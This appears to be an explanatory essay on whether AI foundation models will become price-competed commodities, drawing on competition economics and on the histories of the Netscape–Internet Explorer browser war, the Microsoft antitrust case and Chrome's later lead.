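# Will foundation models become commodities? The evidence from browsers, spreadsheets and AI prices

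## The commodity argument and how to test it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can do many different tasks, from translation to programming. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Training a model takes an enormous amount of computing. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The developer pays for training once per model, and for inference every time someone sends a request.

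Some customers pay a monthly subscription for an app. Companies that build models into their own software usually send requests to the model through an interface called an API and pay by the token. A token is a unit of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its licensed partners. Other developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen models and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, release open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model, subject to its licence. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) that openness is a matter of degree. Even when the weights are free to download, someone has to pay for the computers that run the model. Alibaba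 charges customers to run Qwen for them, but it cannot charge much more than the computing costs if other hosting companies can download the same weights and offer the same service.

Many analysts expect foundation models to become commodities, meaning products that buyers treat as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. If they are right, the companies that build the models will earn thin margins on a technology that almost everyone uses, and may never recover what they spent on training.

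### From the 2023 memo to the 2026 argument

The argument first drew wide attention in May 2023, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked internal Google document in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In it, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. The investor Warren Buffett uses that word for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business, such as patents, a trusted brand or the lower costs that come with size, as Daniel (2023) explains in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*.

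The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet two months earlier, and Sernau listed what outsiders had done with them since. One ran the model, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a miniature computer for hobbyists. University researchers spent about $300 training a small derivative, Vicuna, which roughly matched Google's own chatbot on a test that even Sernau called suspect. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good, and that Google should publish some weights and profit from owning the ecosystem around them, as it had with Chrome and Android. This was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. The forecast has held up poorly. Three years later, companies wanted more inference than sellers had the capacity to supply, much of it from closed models.

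Analysts now make the more modest claim that open-weight models can stop a closed seller from charging much more if they are good enough, even if they don't match the best closed models or take many of their customers. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, an industry analyst's newsletter, writes that they "don't need to win market share to set the price".

Benedict Evans, a long-time technology analyst, is one of the best-known defenders of the wider argument. In May 2025 he told a London conference that the leading AI companies had no moat except access to capital (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). He made a longer case in July 2026 in *Ways to think about token pricing* (Evans, 2026). He wrote that the developers of frontier models (the few most capable at any given time) use mostly the same science and training data and get mostly the same results. Nobody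 has found a network effect, a gain in a model's value to each user as more people use it, that would let one company pull ahead and stay there. Companies that fall behind can also buy their way back. Evans points out that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had both returned to the leaderboards, from nothing, within the previous six months. The price of a token has to settle between what it costs the seller and what it earns the buyer, and Evans thinks competition is pushing it towards the seller's cost.

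Evans hedges this argument heavily. Some uses may always need the best model available, the frontier may keep moving, the number of competitors may shrink, or models may come to do the work of whole software products. Any of these could give a seller lasting pricing power, the ability to keep price well above marginal cost without losing most customers, but each requires a change from the mid-2026 market.

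Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur of Princeton use economic theory to reach a similar view of the model business in *Up the Stack* (2026). They list the conditions under which price competition becomes ruinous and find nearly all of them in inference. At least three companies sell frontier models that perform alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see this. The sellers have similar costs because research findings spread quickly. They can serve customers anywhere, unlike a railway with a local monopoly, and can change prices at will. Customers can easily change supplier by using routing software, which sends each request to whichever model they prefer.

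Their argument applies only to the models themselves. They expect the labs to escape commoditization by selling products built on models, like ChatGPT and Claude Code, which can become hard for customers to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also argues that the pressure falls on the model within a broader bundle of services, and adds that if a company depends too much on the model alone, its margins could shrink before it has built anything else.

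### Price competition between identical sellers

The theory behind the commodity argument dates from 1883, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand reviewed a book on competition. Suppose two companies sell identical products, each unit costs either company $0.60 to supply, and customers always buy from the cheaper one. If one charges $1.00, the other can charge $0.99 and take every customer. The first then has a reason to charge $0.98. The undercutting continues until the price reaches $0.60, the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because it takes only two sellers, when one would expect a market with two companies to be more like a monopoly than like a market with many sellers.

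For a foundation model the trouble is that marginal cost leaves out training. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on automation, gives the condition under which a developer will train a model at all:

(price − marginal cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

At Bertrand's price the bracket equals zero, so no amount of usage can cover the cost of training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel a stylised example in February 2026, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion of revenue, leaving $2 billion. If rivals forced the model's price down to the cost of running it, the same usage would bring in only $1 billion, and the developer would lose the $1 billion it had spent on training.

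Narayanan and Kapur do a similar calculation for the whole industry. They take projections that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, assume a net margin of 5%, and find that recovering the money over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. These figures are probably too high. Net margin is what remains after depreciation, which already includes the cost of data centres, so the calculation seems to count much of the investment twice. Even so, if margins are thin enough, high sales volume will not recover the investment.

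But nobody who foresaw such a price would train the next model, so the paradox is unlikely to last in its pure form. Some sellers would stop developing frontier models, leaving the rest with fewer competitors. Even before any left, Bertrand's result depends on three assumptions that often don't hold in real markets.

One is unlimited capacity. Bertrand's sellers can serve the whole market at a moment's notice, while real ones must build first. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, studied two companies that each choose how much capacity to build, learn what the other has built, and only then compete on price. A company already selling all it can make gains nothing by undercutting. The price therefore stays at the higher level that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had calculated in 1838 for companies that compete by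 choosing quantities. In the simplest case, where the price falls by a dollar for every extra unit on the market, the two results are:

Bertrand price = b

Cournot price = (a + 2b) / 3

Here b is the cost per unit and a is the price at which the last buyer stops buying. If a is $10 and b is $1, Bertrand's sellers charge $1 and Cournot's charge $4. A third company would lower Cournot's price to $3.25, still more than three times cost.

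Amodei relied on this result in the interview, arguing that margins do not settle at zero in an industry of three or four companies. He has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but AI companies do buy much of their computing capacity well ahead, based on a guess about demand, which is close to the sequence Kreps and Scheinkman describe. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the present scarcity of tokens is temporary. This answers only part of the argument, because the Cournot price depends on companies committing to capacity before they set prices, and it can hold without a shortage. It fails if labs overbuild, or if they can rent spare data centres quickly enough to take a rival's customers. Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless" to debate in the abstract which of the two theories was right, since the answer depends on the details of each market.

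Bertrand also assumed identical products. Narayanan and Kapur infer that models are close to identical from the way they cluster near the top of the benchmarks. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini differ in style and are good at different kinds of coding. Both observations could be true, since a benchmark averages over many tasks and a customer usually cares about a few. If customers prefer different models, a seller who undercuts its rivals by a cent wins only the customers who were nearly indifferent, so prices can stay above cost.

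The remaining assumption is that customers face no switching costs. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes a switching cost as an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again with a new one. Such costs can divide up a market even when the products are identical, because each seller concentrates on its existing customers and competes less hard for its rivals' customers. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise prices and profits, although Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this from real markets. Sellers who expect to lock customers in also compete fiercely for them beforehand, with introductory offers and price wars. Low prices early in a market may therefore be an investment in later profits.

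Switching between models may be harder than Narayanan and Kapur suppose. Xu and colleagues argue that a company's staff gradually learn a model's strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it, and that some of this knowledge is useless with another model. In their mathematical model, a developer facing a customer who learns quickly does best to charge a low fee at first, so that the customer gains experience and stays. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers also use different formats for connecting a model to outside tools, so switching can become harder even as tokens get cheaper.

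Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that needed heavy investment (railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chipmaking) and found that only cloud computing and chipmaking kept good margins. Cloud companies kept theirs through switching costs, such as fees for moving data out and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC became almost the only company able to make the most advanced chips. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up. Telecoms companies expanded their networks so fast in the late 1990s that prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor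 returns of railways, electricity and telecoms, and if he is right, those industries are weak evidence of what competition alone would do to AI.

### Price, margin, share and value

A falling price, a thin margin, a large market share and value capture are separate measurements that can move independently, but arguments about commoditisation often treat them as one. Value capture is the share of the benefit a product creates that its seller keeps as profit.

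The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, cites a 41% fall in prices, and a cut of more than 80% on OpenAI's Luna model, as signs that models have become commodities. But prices also fall when a product becomes cheaper to supply, and then the seller may be no worse off. The usual way to tell the difference is an index that the economist Abba Lerner formalised in 1934:

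Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index is zero when price equals marginal cost, as in Bertrand's result, and approaches one as marginal cost becomes negligible. A seller who charges $1.00 for something that costs $0.60 has an index of 40%. If better chips halve both figures, the price falls to $0.50 and the index stays at 40%. If instead a rival forces the price down to $0.65 while the cost stays at $0.60, the index drops to about 8%. Only the second price fall is evidence of commoditisation, even though the first is larger. Companies usually report gross margin, which is close to the Lerner index when each extra unit costs about the same to supply, though accountants may include some costs that do not vary with usage.

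It also matters which price is falling, because earlier levels of performance were getting cheaper while the best performance was getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price per token generally declined, but the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year because the newest models used so many more tokens.

Market share can mislead in the opposite direction. A company can always gain customers by giving up margin, and Tunguz says OpenAI cut Luna's price to win share. A good margin doesn't guarantee that a company captures much of the value, either. Evans observes that TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips and high margins, yet it earned $53 billion in a year, less than half of what Apple earned. Mobile networks did worse. They built an industry with a trillion dollars of annual revenue, but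 their share prices stayed roughly flat over twenty years, and companies further up the stack captured the value.

### The ceiling that a rival sets

In the interview, Patel put the underlying principle to Amodei in a few words: "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is". A customer who leaves for a cheaper rival saves the difference in price, gives up whatever the better product was worth on top, and bears the cost of switching. The most that a seller can charge is therefore:

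price ceiling = rival's price + extra value of the better product + switching cost

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the ceiling is. Suppose a company wants an AI model to do a task, and each success is worth $10. A closed model succeeds 90% of the time and costs its seller $0.60 per task to run. An open-weight model succeeds 80% of the time, and hosting companies charge $0.20 per task for it. Switching would cost the customer $0.10 per task. The closed model's extra reliability is worth 10% of $10, or $1.00, so its seller can charge up to $0.20 + $0.10 + $1.00 = $1.30 per task. The table also gives two variations.

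| Best alternative | Its price | Extra value of the closed model | Switching cost | Price ceiling | Margin at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, 80% success | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.30 | 54% |
| Open model, 88% success | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.50 | None: below the $0.60 cost |
| Equally good closed rival | $0.60 | $0.00 | $0.10 | $0.70 | 14% |

If the open model improves by eight percentage points, a healthy business can no longer cover its running costs, even though the closed model has not changed. The break-even point is 87%. An equally good closed rival that sells at cost does nearly as much damage, even if open-weight models do not improve. When there are several alternatives, the lowest price ceiling among them limits what the seller can charge. This holds even if no customers switch, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes the same point about real open-weight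 releases. A small market share for open models is therefore weak evidence that they do not matter.

The value of the task matters as much as the quality of the models. On a task worth $100, the original 80% rival would cap the closed model's price at $10.30, leaving a margin of 94%. On a task worth less than $3, the capped price would not cover the closed model's running cost. The same two models can therefore look like commodities in one line of work but not in another, which is why Evans puts so much weight on how many uses need a frontier model.

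The example also shows the difference between margin and value capture. In the first row, the closed model produces $9.00 of expected benefit per task, and its seller keeps $0.70 before paying for training. The seller earns a 54% margin and captures about 8% of the value.

The figures rest on the simplifying assumption that a failed task is lost. If the customer can spot a failure and retry once, and second attempts succeed as often as first ones, the open model finishes 96% of tasks at an average price of $0.24, against 99% for the closed model. The ceiling then falls to about $0.58 per attempt, again below cost. Closed models therefore face more competition from cheap rivals on work that is easy to check, such as code with automated tests, than on work whose mistakes go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapur likewise expect buyers who cannot judge quality to rely on a seller's reputation, which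 weakens competition on price.

### What older software can add

Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet have each stayed dominant for many years against free rivals. The counter-argument is that cheap substitutes therefore need not displace the leading foundation models or make their prices collapse.

Evans warns that "analogies don't have predictive value", including the comparisons with mobile data and chipmaking in the same essay. Many clever people once expected Google's Android to beat Apple's iPhone software because Android was open, and open Windows PCs had beaten the closed Macintosh in the 1990s. They matched the cases on that one feature and missed the others. Although a past case can't show how likely foundation models are to become commodities, it can disprove a general rule, such as the rule that free rivals always drive a leader's price down to cost. It can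 also show which part of the price ceiling protected a leader, so that one can check whether foundation models have anything equivalent.

The same four questions apply to the browser, spreadsheet and AI cases. Who led, and for how long? What did the leader charge, if anything? What protected the lead: a better product, switching costs, a network effect, control over distribution, or something else that rivals could not copy? And did the profit go to the leading product, another product of the same company, or a different company?

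## Netscape against Internet Explorer, 1994 to 2003

In January 1996, Netscape was selling its Navigator browser, which accounted for more than 80% of web browsing. By late summer 1998, Navigator was free and had about half of the market, and Microsoft's free Internet Explorer had the other half. Microsoft also owned Windows, the operating system on most PCs, and used it to influence which browser people found when they first went online. Commentators now compare OpenAI with Netscape because this history seems to fit the commodity argument, but Microsoft's control of Windows complicates the comparison.

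Much of the evidence comes from the antitrust suits that the US government and a group of states filed against Microsoft in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his *Findings of Fact* in November 1999, after a 76-day trial. The *Findings* draw heavily on Microsoft's internal emails.

### From $15 a copy to nothing

Netscape released Navigator in December 1994, and it soon became by far the most popular browser among consumers. Licences brought in a significant part of the company's revenue. Internet providers, which gave subscribers a browser along with their connection software, paid $15–20 a copy. One provider, MCI, told Microsoft it had committed to pay Netscape $5–10 million.

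An extra copy cost Netscape almost nothing, so these prices were nearly all margin. But Netscape needed the margin to pay for research and development, as Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*. Developers of foundation models likewise need margin to pay for training.

Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995. As late as June, it had planned to sell the browser in a package of extras for Windows 95. Instead it included the browser in Windows at no extra charge and never charged for separate copies. In 1997 some middle managers proposed charging for parts of version 4, but senior executives refused because a price would slow adoption.

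Netscape made its own browser free in January 1998. Microsoft could pay for its browser out of Windows profits, but Netscape had no such business, and the loss of revenue held back its technical work. That year it decided it could no longer afford to maintain the Java software it shipped with Navigator, which let Java programs run on different kinds of computer.

Microsoft estimated internally that Navigator had 55% of browser usage in November 1997 and that Internet Explorer had 36%, up from about 5% at the start of 1996. AdKnowledge, which delivered web advertisements and logged the browser that displayed each one, recorded a near tie in August 1998, with Internet Explorer at 49% and Navigator at 48%. Microsoft's economic witness, Richard Schmalensee, presented a survey in which Navigator's share held steady through most of 1997. The judge gave the survey no weight because many respondents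 had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft itself had relied on other figures.

Navigator kept gaining users throughout this period. According to one estimate that AOL relied on, Navigator had 15 million American users in 1996 and 33 million in December 1998. The web was growing so quickly that Navigator's audience more than doubled even as Netscape lost much of its market share and stopped charging for the browser.

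Netscape's audience was still worth a lot of money in November 1998, when AOL, the largest American internet provider, agreed to buy the company for $4.3 billion in shares. AOL wanted Netscape's popular website, e-commerce business, brand and staff. It also wanted an alternative browser in case it fell out with Microsoft, but it kept Internet Explorer as the main browser in its service. In 2003 AOL closed Netscape's browser group, and the non-profit Mozilla Foundation took over the code.

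### Why Microsoft gave its browser away

People bought Windows largely because so many programs ran on it, and programmers wrote for Windows because so many people had it. Navigator threatened this cycle because programmers could write software that ran on the browser, which itself ran on more than fifteen operating systems. If enough programs had run inside Navigator, PC buyers could have chosen among operating systems on quality and price. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, warned his executives in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

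The threat was still remote. Windows 98 offered programmers nearly 10,000 functions to build on, while Navigator and Java together offered fewer than 1,000. But Microsoft had so much to lose that even a remote threat justified a large expense. Giving a product away to protect another one makes sense if:

cost of the campaign + revenue given up < reduction in the risk of losing the other business × value of that business

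Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and about $30 million marketing it. If Windows made a profit of $3 billion a year (an invented figure), spending $130 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the risk of losing that profit by a little over four percentage points, before counting the licence fees that Microsoft gave up. Netscape had no monopoly to protect, so it could not justify its spending in the same way.

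A free browser might also have made Windows more attractive to buyers, which would be an ordinary commercial reason to include one. The District Court accepted this as part of the explanation but thought it could not account for how far Microsoft went. Navigator made a Windows PC just as useful on the internet as Internet Explorer did. Microsoft also threatened to stop developing Office for the Macintosh unless Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser there, a change that could not have increased sales of Windows.

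### How Internet Explorer reached its users

Because Internet Explorer was free, Netscape could charge only for Navigator's extra quality and for the trouble of switching. People new to the web had no browser to switch from, so they would pay only for the extra quality.

Microsoft offered Internet Explorer to some distributors at a price below zero. It offered MCI a marketing credit of $5, up to a total of $5 million, for each copy MCI gave to a customer who did not already have one. It also agreed to pay AOL as much as $2.1 million for moving existing subscribers to software that included Internet Explorer. Netscape could not have kept these distributors on price alone without paying them too.

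The retail price of browsers might have fallen to zero even without Microsoft's campaign. IBM had announced in September 1994 that its operating system would include web browsing at no extra charge, and the judge thought Microsoft might have done the same anyway. He did not think Microsoft would have given the browser to internet providers and Apple without the campaign. Netscape would therefore probably have lost its retail sales in either case, but its $15–20 licences might have lasted longer.

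Internet Explorer had a second advantage, independent of its price: it came installed on new PCs. Microsoft required PC makers to ship it with Windows and forbade them to remove it. They could add Navigator, but beginners confused by two browsers might call the helpline, and a few calls could wipe out the profit on a PC. Microsoft also offered manufacturers discounts on Windows for favouring its browser. Compaq, which had removed the Internet Explorer icon from some of its PCs, agreed to restore it and later to promote only Internet Explorer. Microsoft then guaranteed Compaq a lower price for Windows than any other manufacturer paid. IBM refused to promote Internet Explorer exclusively and paid significantly more for Windows than Compaq did.

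By January 1998 Netscape had almost lost this channel. Microsoft divided the PC market into sixty segments, covering four types of computer from each of fifteen manufacturers, and Navigator shipped in only four segments. People could still download it, but that was slow and unreliable over a telephone line. Netscape also distributed tens of millions of copies on disc, but recipients of such mass mailings used fewer than 2% of the discs as intended. For a beginner whose PC already had a browser, Navigator had to be good enough to justify the effort of getting it, so the switching cost in the price ceiling now worked against Netscape.

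Microsoft won over internet providers with separate agreements. In March 1996 it offered AOL free use of Internet Explorer, engineering help and a place in a folder on the Windows desktop. In return, AOL agreed to limit other browsers to 15% of the copies it shipped and not to tell subscribers they could use Navigator with its service. The share of AOL subscribers whose software included Internet Explorer rose from 34% to 92% in the year to January 1998. Microsoft made similar agreements with other large providers, and fourteen of the fifteen largest in North America accepted tight restrictions.

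AOL's behaviour after it bought Netscape suggests how much these agreements were worth. Its executives told the board that replacing Internet Explorer with Netscape's browser would move the market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour. AOL decided against it. Microsoft had made clear that if AOL switched, it would lose its place in Windows, which had supplied 11% of its new subscribers in the previous financial year.

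None of this would have worked with a bad browser, and the first Internet Explorer was plainly worse than Navigator. Microsoft expanded its browser team from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than a thousand people in 1999. Reviewers praised version 3, released in 1996, and some rated it as highly as Navigator. After version 4 appeared in late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred it as preferred Navigator. It still gave Navigator users little reason to switch, and Microsoft concluded in an internal review in 1998 that customers saw version 4 "as a commodity".

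### Distribution or quality

Microsoft improved its browser and expanded its distribution at the same time, so overall market shares cannot show which mattered more. To separate the two effects, Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin (2010), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, studied how quickly people moved to new versions of a browser, and then what determined each brand's share. Comparing versions of the same browser removes the effect of brand loyalty. People who choose on quality should upgrade soon after a better version appears, while people who use whatever they are given should upgrade when they buy a new PC. Bresnahan and Yin found that distribution with PCs had a larger effect than technical improvement, both on whether people used the newest version and on which brand they chose.

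The trial record gives an idea of the size of the effect, because internet providers had signed different agreements. The District Court used AdKnowledge's data to compare Internet Explorer's share among their subscribers:

| Subscribers to | January 1997 | August 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL and CompuServe, under the tightest restrictions | 22% | 87% | 65 points |
| All internet providers | 22% | 49% | 27 points |
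| Providers under no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% | about 10 points |

Internet Explorer was free and improving for everyone, and people in every group were buying PCs that came with it. Among subscribers to unrestricted providers, these advantages together raised its share by only about ten percentage points in nineteen months.

The remaining 55 points at AOL and CompuServe were probably not all due to the restrictions. AOL's customers were less experienced than most, so they were more likely to keep whichever browser came with the service. AOL had also built Internet Explorer into its own software, which made any other browser less convenient. Quality had some influence on AOL's choice too, because Microsoft had already divided its browser into components that AOL could build into its service, while Netscape had only promised to do so. But Steve Case, AOL's chairman, insisted on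 a place on the Windows desktop as a condition of the deal, and AOL would have preferred to offer Navigator as well.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that better products usually win in software, and they used the history of spreadsheets to support this. According to a review published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, they found that differences in quality could also explain Internet Explorer's gains. They also noted that many of Microsoft's applications had succeeded first on the Macintosh, where owning Windows gave the company no advantage.

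The Independent Institute, which published the book, cites two more of their examples. Intuit's personal finance program Quicken stayed ahead of Microsoft Money despite Microsoft's heavy promotion, and AOL gained market share although Microsoft had built its own online service, MSN, into Windows. Quicken is a fair example of Microsoft failing to win a market with money and marketing, but AOL is a poor one because it had excellent distribution of its own. When Microsoft staff bought PCs from five manufacturers to prepare for talks with AOL, they found AOL's software already installed and more prominent than MSN. Microsoft then gave AOL a place in Windows.

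A study by Tellis, Yin (not Pai-Ling Yin) and Niraj found that better software generally prevails after a short delay, and Ratchford (2009) accepts it as compelling in *Quality May Not Win*. The browser market looks like an exception. Internet Explorer began to take users from Navigator quickly after version 3 had roughly caught up, months before version 4 won many comparisons. It therefore seems to have needed only to be about as good as Navigator.

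At the other extreme, Vries, Vries and Oshri (2008) write in *Standard-Setting Mechanisms in Open Source Software* that Internet Explorer won although it was inferior. The early versions were inferior, but by 1997 reviewers were evenly divided. The evidence favours Bresnahan and Yin. Better quality made Internet Explorer acceptable, and distribution then brought it most of its users. Liebowitz and Margolis can explain why it started gaining ground when it did, but not why AOL customers and customers of an unrestricted provider behaved so differently when they used much the same software.

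### What the appeals court upheld

Jackson ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had broken antitrust law in three ways, and ordered it to split into two companies. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), reached a different result on each of the three:

| Jackson's ruling | Decision on appeal |
|---|---|
| Microsoft illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems | Upheld in most respects |
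| It illegally attempted to monopolise the browser market | Reversed |
| It illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows | Sent back for reconsideration under a less strict test |

The judges also threw out the order to split the company, because Jackson had held no hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. They found no evidence of actual bias, however, and rejected Microsoft's request to discard his findings of fact.

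On the main charge, the Court of Appeals held that nearly all of the restrictions on PC makers were illegal. Microsoft argued that Netscape could still distribute Navigator in other ways. The judges replied that Microsoft had shut Netscape out of the cost-efficient ones, and had reduced Navigator's share "not by improving its own product" but by stopping PC makers from promoting Navigator. They also condemned Microsoft's exclusive agreements with internet providers, but not its decision to give its browser away.

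This weakens Netscape's value as a precedent for foundation models. Navigator's retail price would probably have disappeared anyway, since a lawful free browser of similar quality came with Windows. But Netscape also lost the distributors that had been paying for Navigator, and Microsoft's illegal conduct played a large part in that loss. Without that conduct, Netscape would still have faced a free substitute, but it would have had a fair chance to reach new users. We can't know how much it could then have charged.

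Like Internet Explorer, an open-weight model gives customers a free or cheap alternative, but its developer usually lacks Microsoft's power to keep competing products away from them. A closer parallel would be a company that gave away a model to protect a monopoly elsewhere and also controlled how people found rival models.

The law was also too slow to help Netscape. By the time of the appeal, more than six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and AOL had already owned Netscape for two years.

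### What Microsoft won

Microsoft earned no revenue from Internet Explorer, and any income it could have made indirectly would have fallen far short of the campaign's cost. But the campaign protected Windows. By 1998 developers could see that Navigator would not become the standard way to browse the web, so they had little reason to write software for it instead of for Windows. Microsoft also gained a large lead in browsers, which it held until Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer at a time when every major browser was free.

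Consumers also gained something. Jackson acknowledged in his findings that competition from Internet Explorer had improved Navigator and that the free browser had made it cheaper to get online, and Microsoft quoted this passage in its response. But he also found that Microsoft's other tactics had harmed consumers by restricting their choice and discouraging innovation.

Microsoft gave up several chances to profit from the web in order to win the browser war. Gates said in 1996 that the company could use its space in Windows to fight for browser share, sell the space to the highest bidder, or promote its own online content. He chose the browser and accepted that this would reduce MSN's advantage over AOL. Microsoft also let internet providers change Internet Explorer's start page, which made the page less valuable to advertisers.

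Much of the profit later made on the web went to companies such as Google and Amazon, whose services worked in any major browser. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson use the browser as one of two cases to explain why dominant companies often do badly when technology changes. They argue that an old business and a new one can interfere with each other within the same organisation. Microsoft used its browser to protect Windows, even when that meant giving up income from the web.

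## Chrome's lead in a market where every browser is free

Internet Explorer had beaten Netscape by 2003, and it still came with new Windows PCs. But over the next ten years it lost most of its market share, first to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome, which has led since 2012. All three browsers were free, so none won by being cheaper.

### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

Microsoft released version 6 of Internet Explorer in August 2001 and did not release version 7 until October 2006. In between, the browser became notorious for security flaws and fell behind on features such as tabs. Microsoft had built the browser to protect Windows, which probably helps explain the gap. Once Netscape had lost, further improvements would have brought in no revenue and might even have revived the threat to Windows from web-based software.

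Mozilla, the non-profit foundation that had taken over Netscape's code, released Firefox in November 2004. Internet Explorer came preinstalled and had about 90% of the market, but it had barely improved for years. People downloaded Firefox 100 million times in its first year, according to Statista's *Chrome Beats Firefox in Battle for No. 2*. Four years later, Fortune (2008) reported figures from the analytics firm Net Applications that put Internet Explorer just under 70% and Firefox above 20% for the first time. Chrome was less than three months old, so it can have contributed little to Internet Explorer's decline.

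Google released the first test version of Chrome in September 2008. Chrome ran the JavaScript code in web pages much faster than the browsers most people were using, which suited Google's Gmail and Maps. It also ran tabs as separate processes, so one crashed page did not bring down the rest. Steve Ballmer, who then ran Microsoft, called Chrome a "rounding error" (Okemwa, 2026, *Former Microsoft CEO dismissed Chrome as irrelevant*). That was a fair description of its early share. StatCounter, which counts page views on about three million websites, gave Chrome 1.4% of desktop browsing in January 2009, but by July 2012 Chrome was in first place.

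| StatCounter, desktop | Chrome | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Safari | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 1% | 65% | 27% | 3% | – |
| January 2010 | 6% | 55% | 32% | 4% | – |
| July 2012 | 34% | 32% | 24% | 7% | – |
| January 2015 | 52% | 21% | 19% | 5% | – |
| November 2018 | 72% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| September 2026 | 66% | retired | 6% | 8% | 15% |

On mobile devices in September 2026, Chrome also had 66%. Apple's Safari had 26%, Samsung's browser 4% and Firefox less than 1%.

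Other trackers give different figures because they cover different websites and count in different ways. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, recorded Chrome at 68% on desktop and 69% on mobile in the third quarter of 2026. Among desktop visitors to Wikipedia and its sister sites, Chrome had only 56% in July 2026 and Firefox had 13%. Chrome is well ahead in all these figures, but they are shares of traffic, so heavy users count for more than light ones.

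### Why bundling was not enough for Edge

Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge in 2015. In January 2020 it rebuilt Edge on Chromium, the open-source code from which Google makes Chrome. Edge and Chrome have since shared an engine, the software that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. This makes Edge a useful test of the reasons people give for Chrome's lead.

| Possible reason for Chrome's lead | Does Chrome have it? | Does Edge have it? |
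|---|---|---|
| A fast engine | Yes | Yes |
| Websites tested on that engine | Yes | Yes |
| A large choice of extensions | Yes | Yes, including most of Chrome's |
| Preinstalled on Windows | No | Yes |
| Preinstalled on Android phones | Yes | Rarely |
| Promotion on Google's websites | Yes | No |
| Users' saved passwords, history and habits | Yes, for most people | For fewer people |

Edge comes with Windows but had only 15% of desktop browsing in September 2026, so being preinstalled is not enough to make a browser the leader. The desktop figures include Macs, but that cannot account for much of the gap. Even if Windows made up only two-thirds of desktop browsing and every Edge user were on Windows, Edge would have about 22% of browsing on Windows.

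Bundling still brings in some users. Microsoft's share of desktop browsing has risen by roughly six percentage points since just before the change to Chromium, when Internet Explorer and the old Edge together had about 9%. ITPro's *Microsoft Edge overtakes Safari as the world's second most popular browser* links part of the growth to the release of Windows 11. But Neowin's *Google Chrome continues crushing other browsers, reaches new all-time high* (2025) describes Microsoft trying hard to win users for Edge without reaching 15%, and Edge was still just under 15% a year later.

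Bundling had worked far better against Netscape, when many PC buyers were new to the web and downloads were slow. By 2020 most buyers already had a favourite browser and could install it in a minute or two.

Google also had powerful distribution. It advertised Chrome on the home page of its search engine, where it could reach most people online at almost no cost. Android then helped Chrome spread on phones, as Windows had once helped Internet Explorer spread on PCs. Statista's *Web Browsers* attributes Chrome's 47% share of mobile browsing in June 2017 to the browser's presence on hundreds of millions of Android devices.

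Preinstallation seems to hold users much better on phones than on computers. Chrome beats Safari on Macs, as TechnologyChecker notes, but not on the iPhone. Mozilla has no phone operating system on which to preinstall Firefox, and TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), using Cloudflare data, puts Firefox at 7.4% of desktop traffic but only 0.7% of mobile traffic. Safari's lead on the iPhone may also be partly due to Apple's long-standing requirement that browsers there use its own engine, which has left rivals less room to be better.

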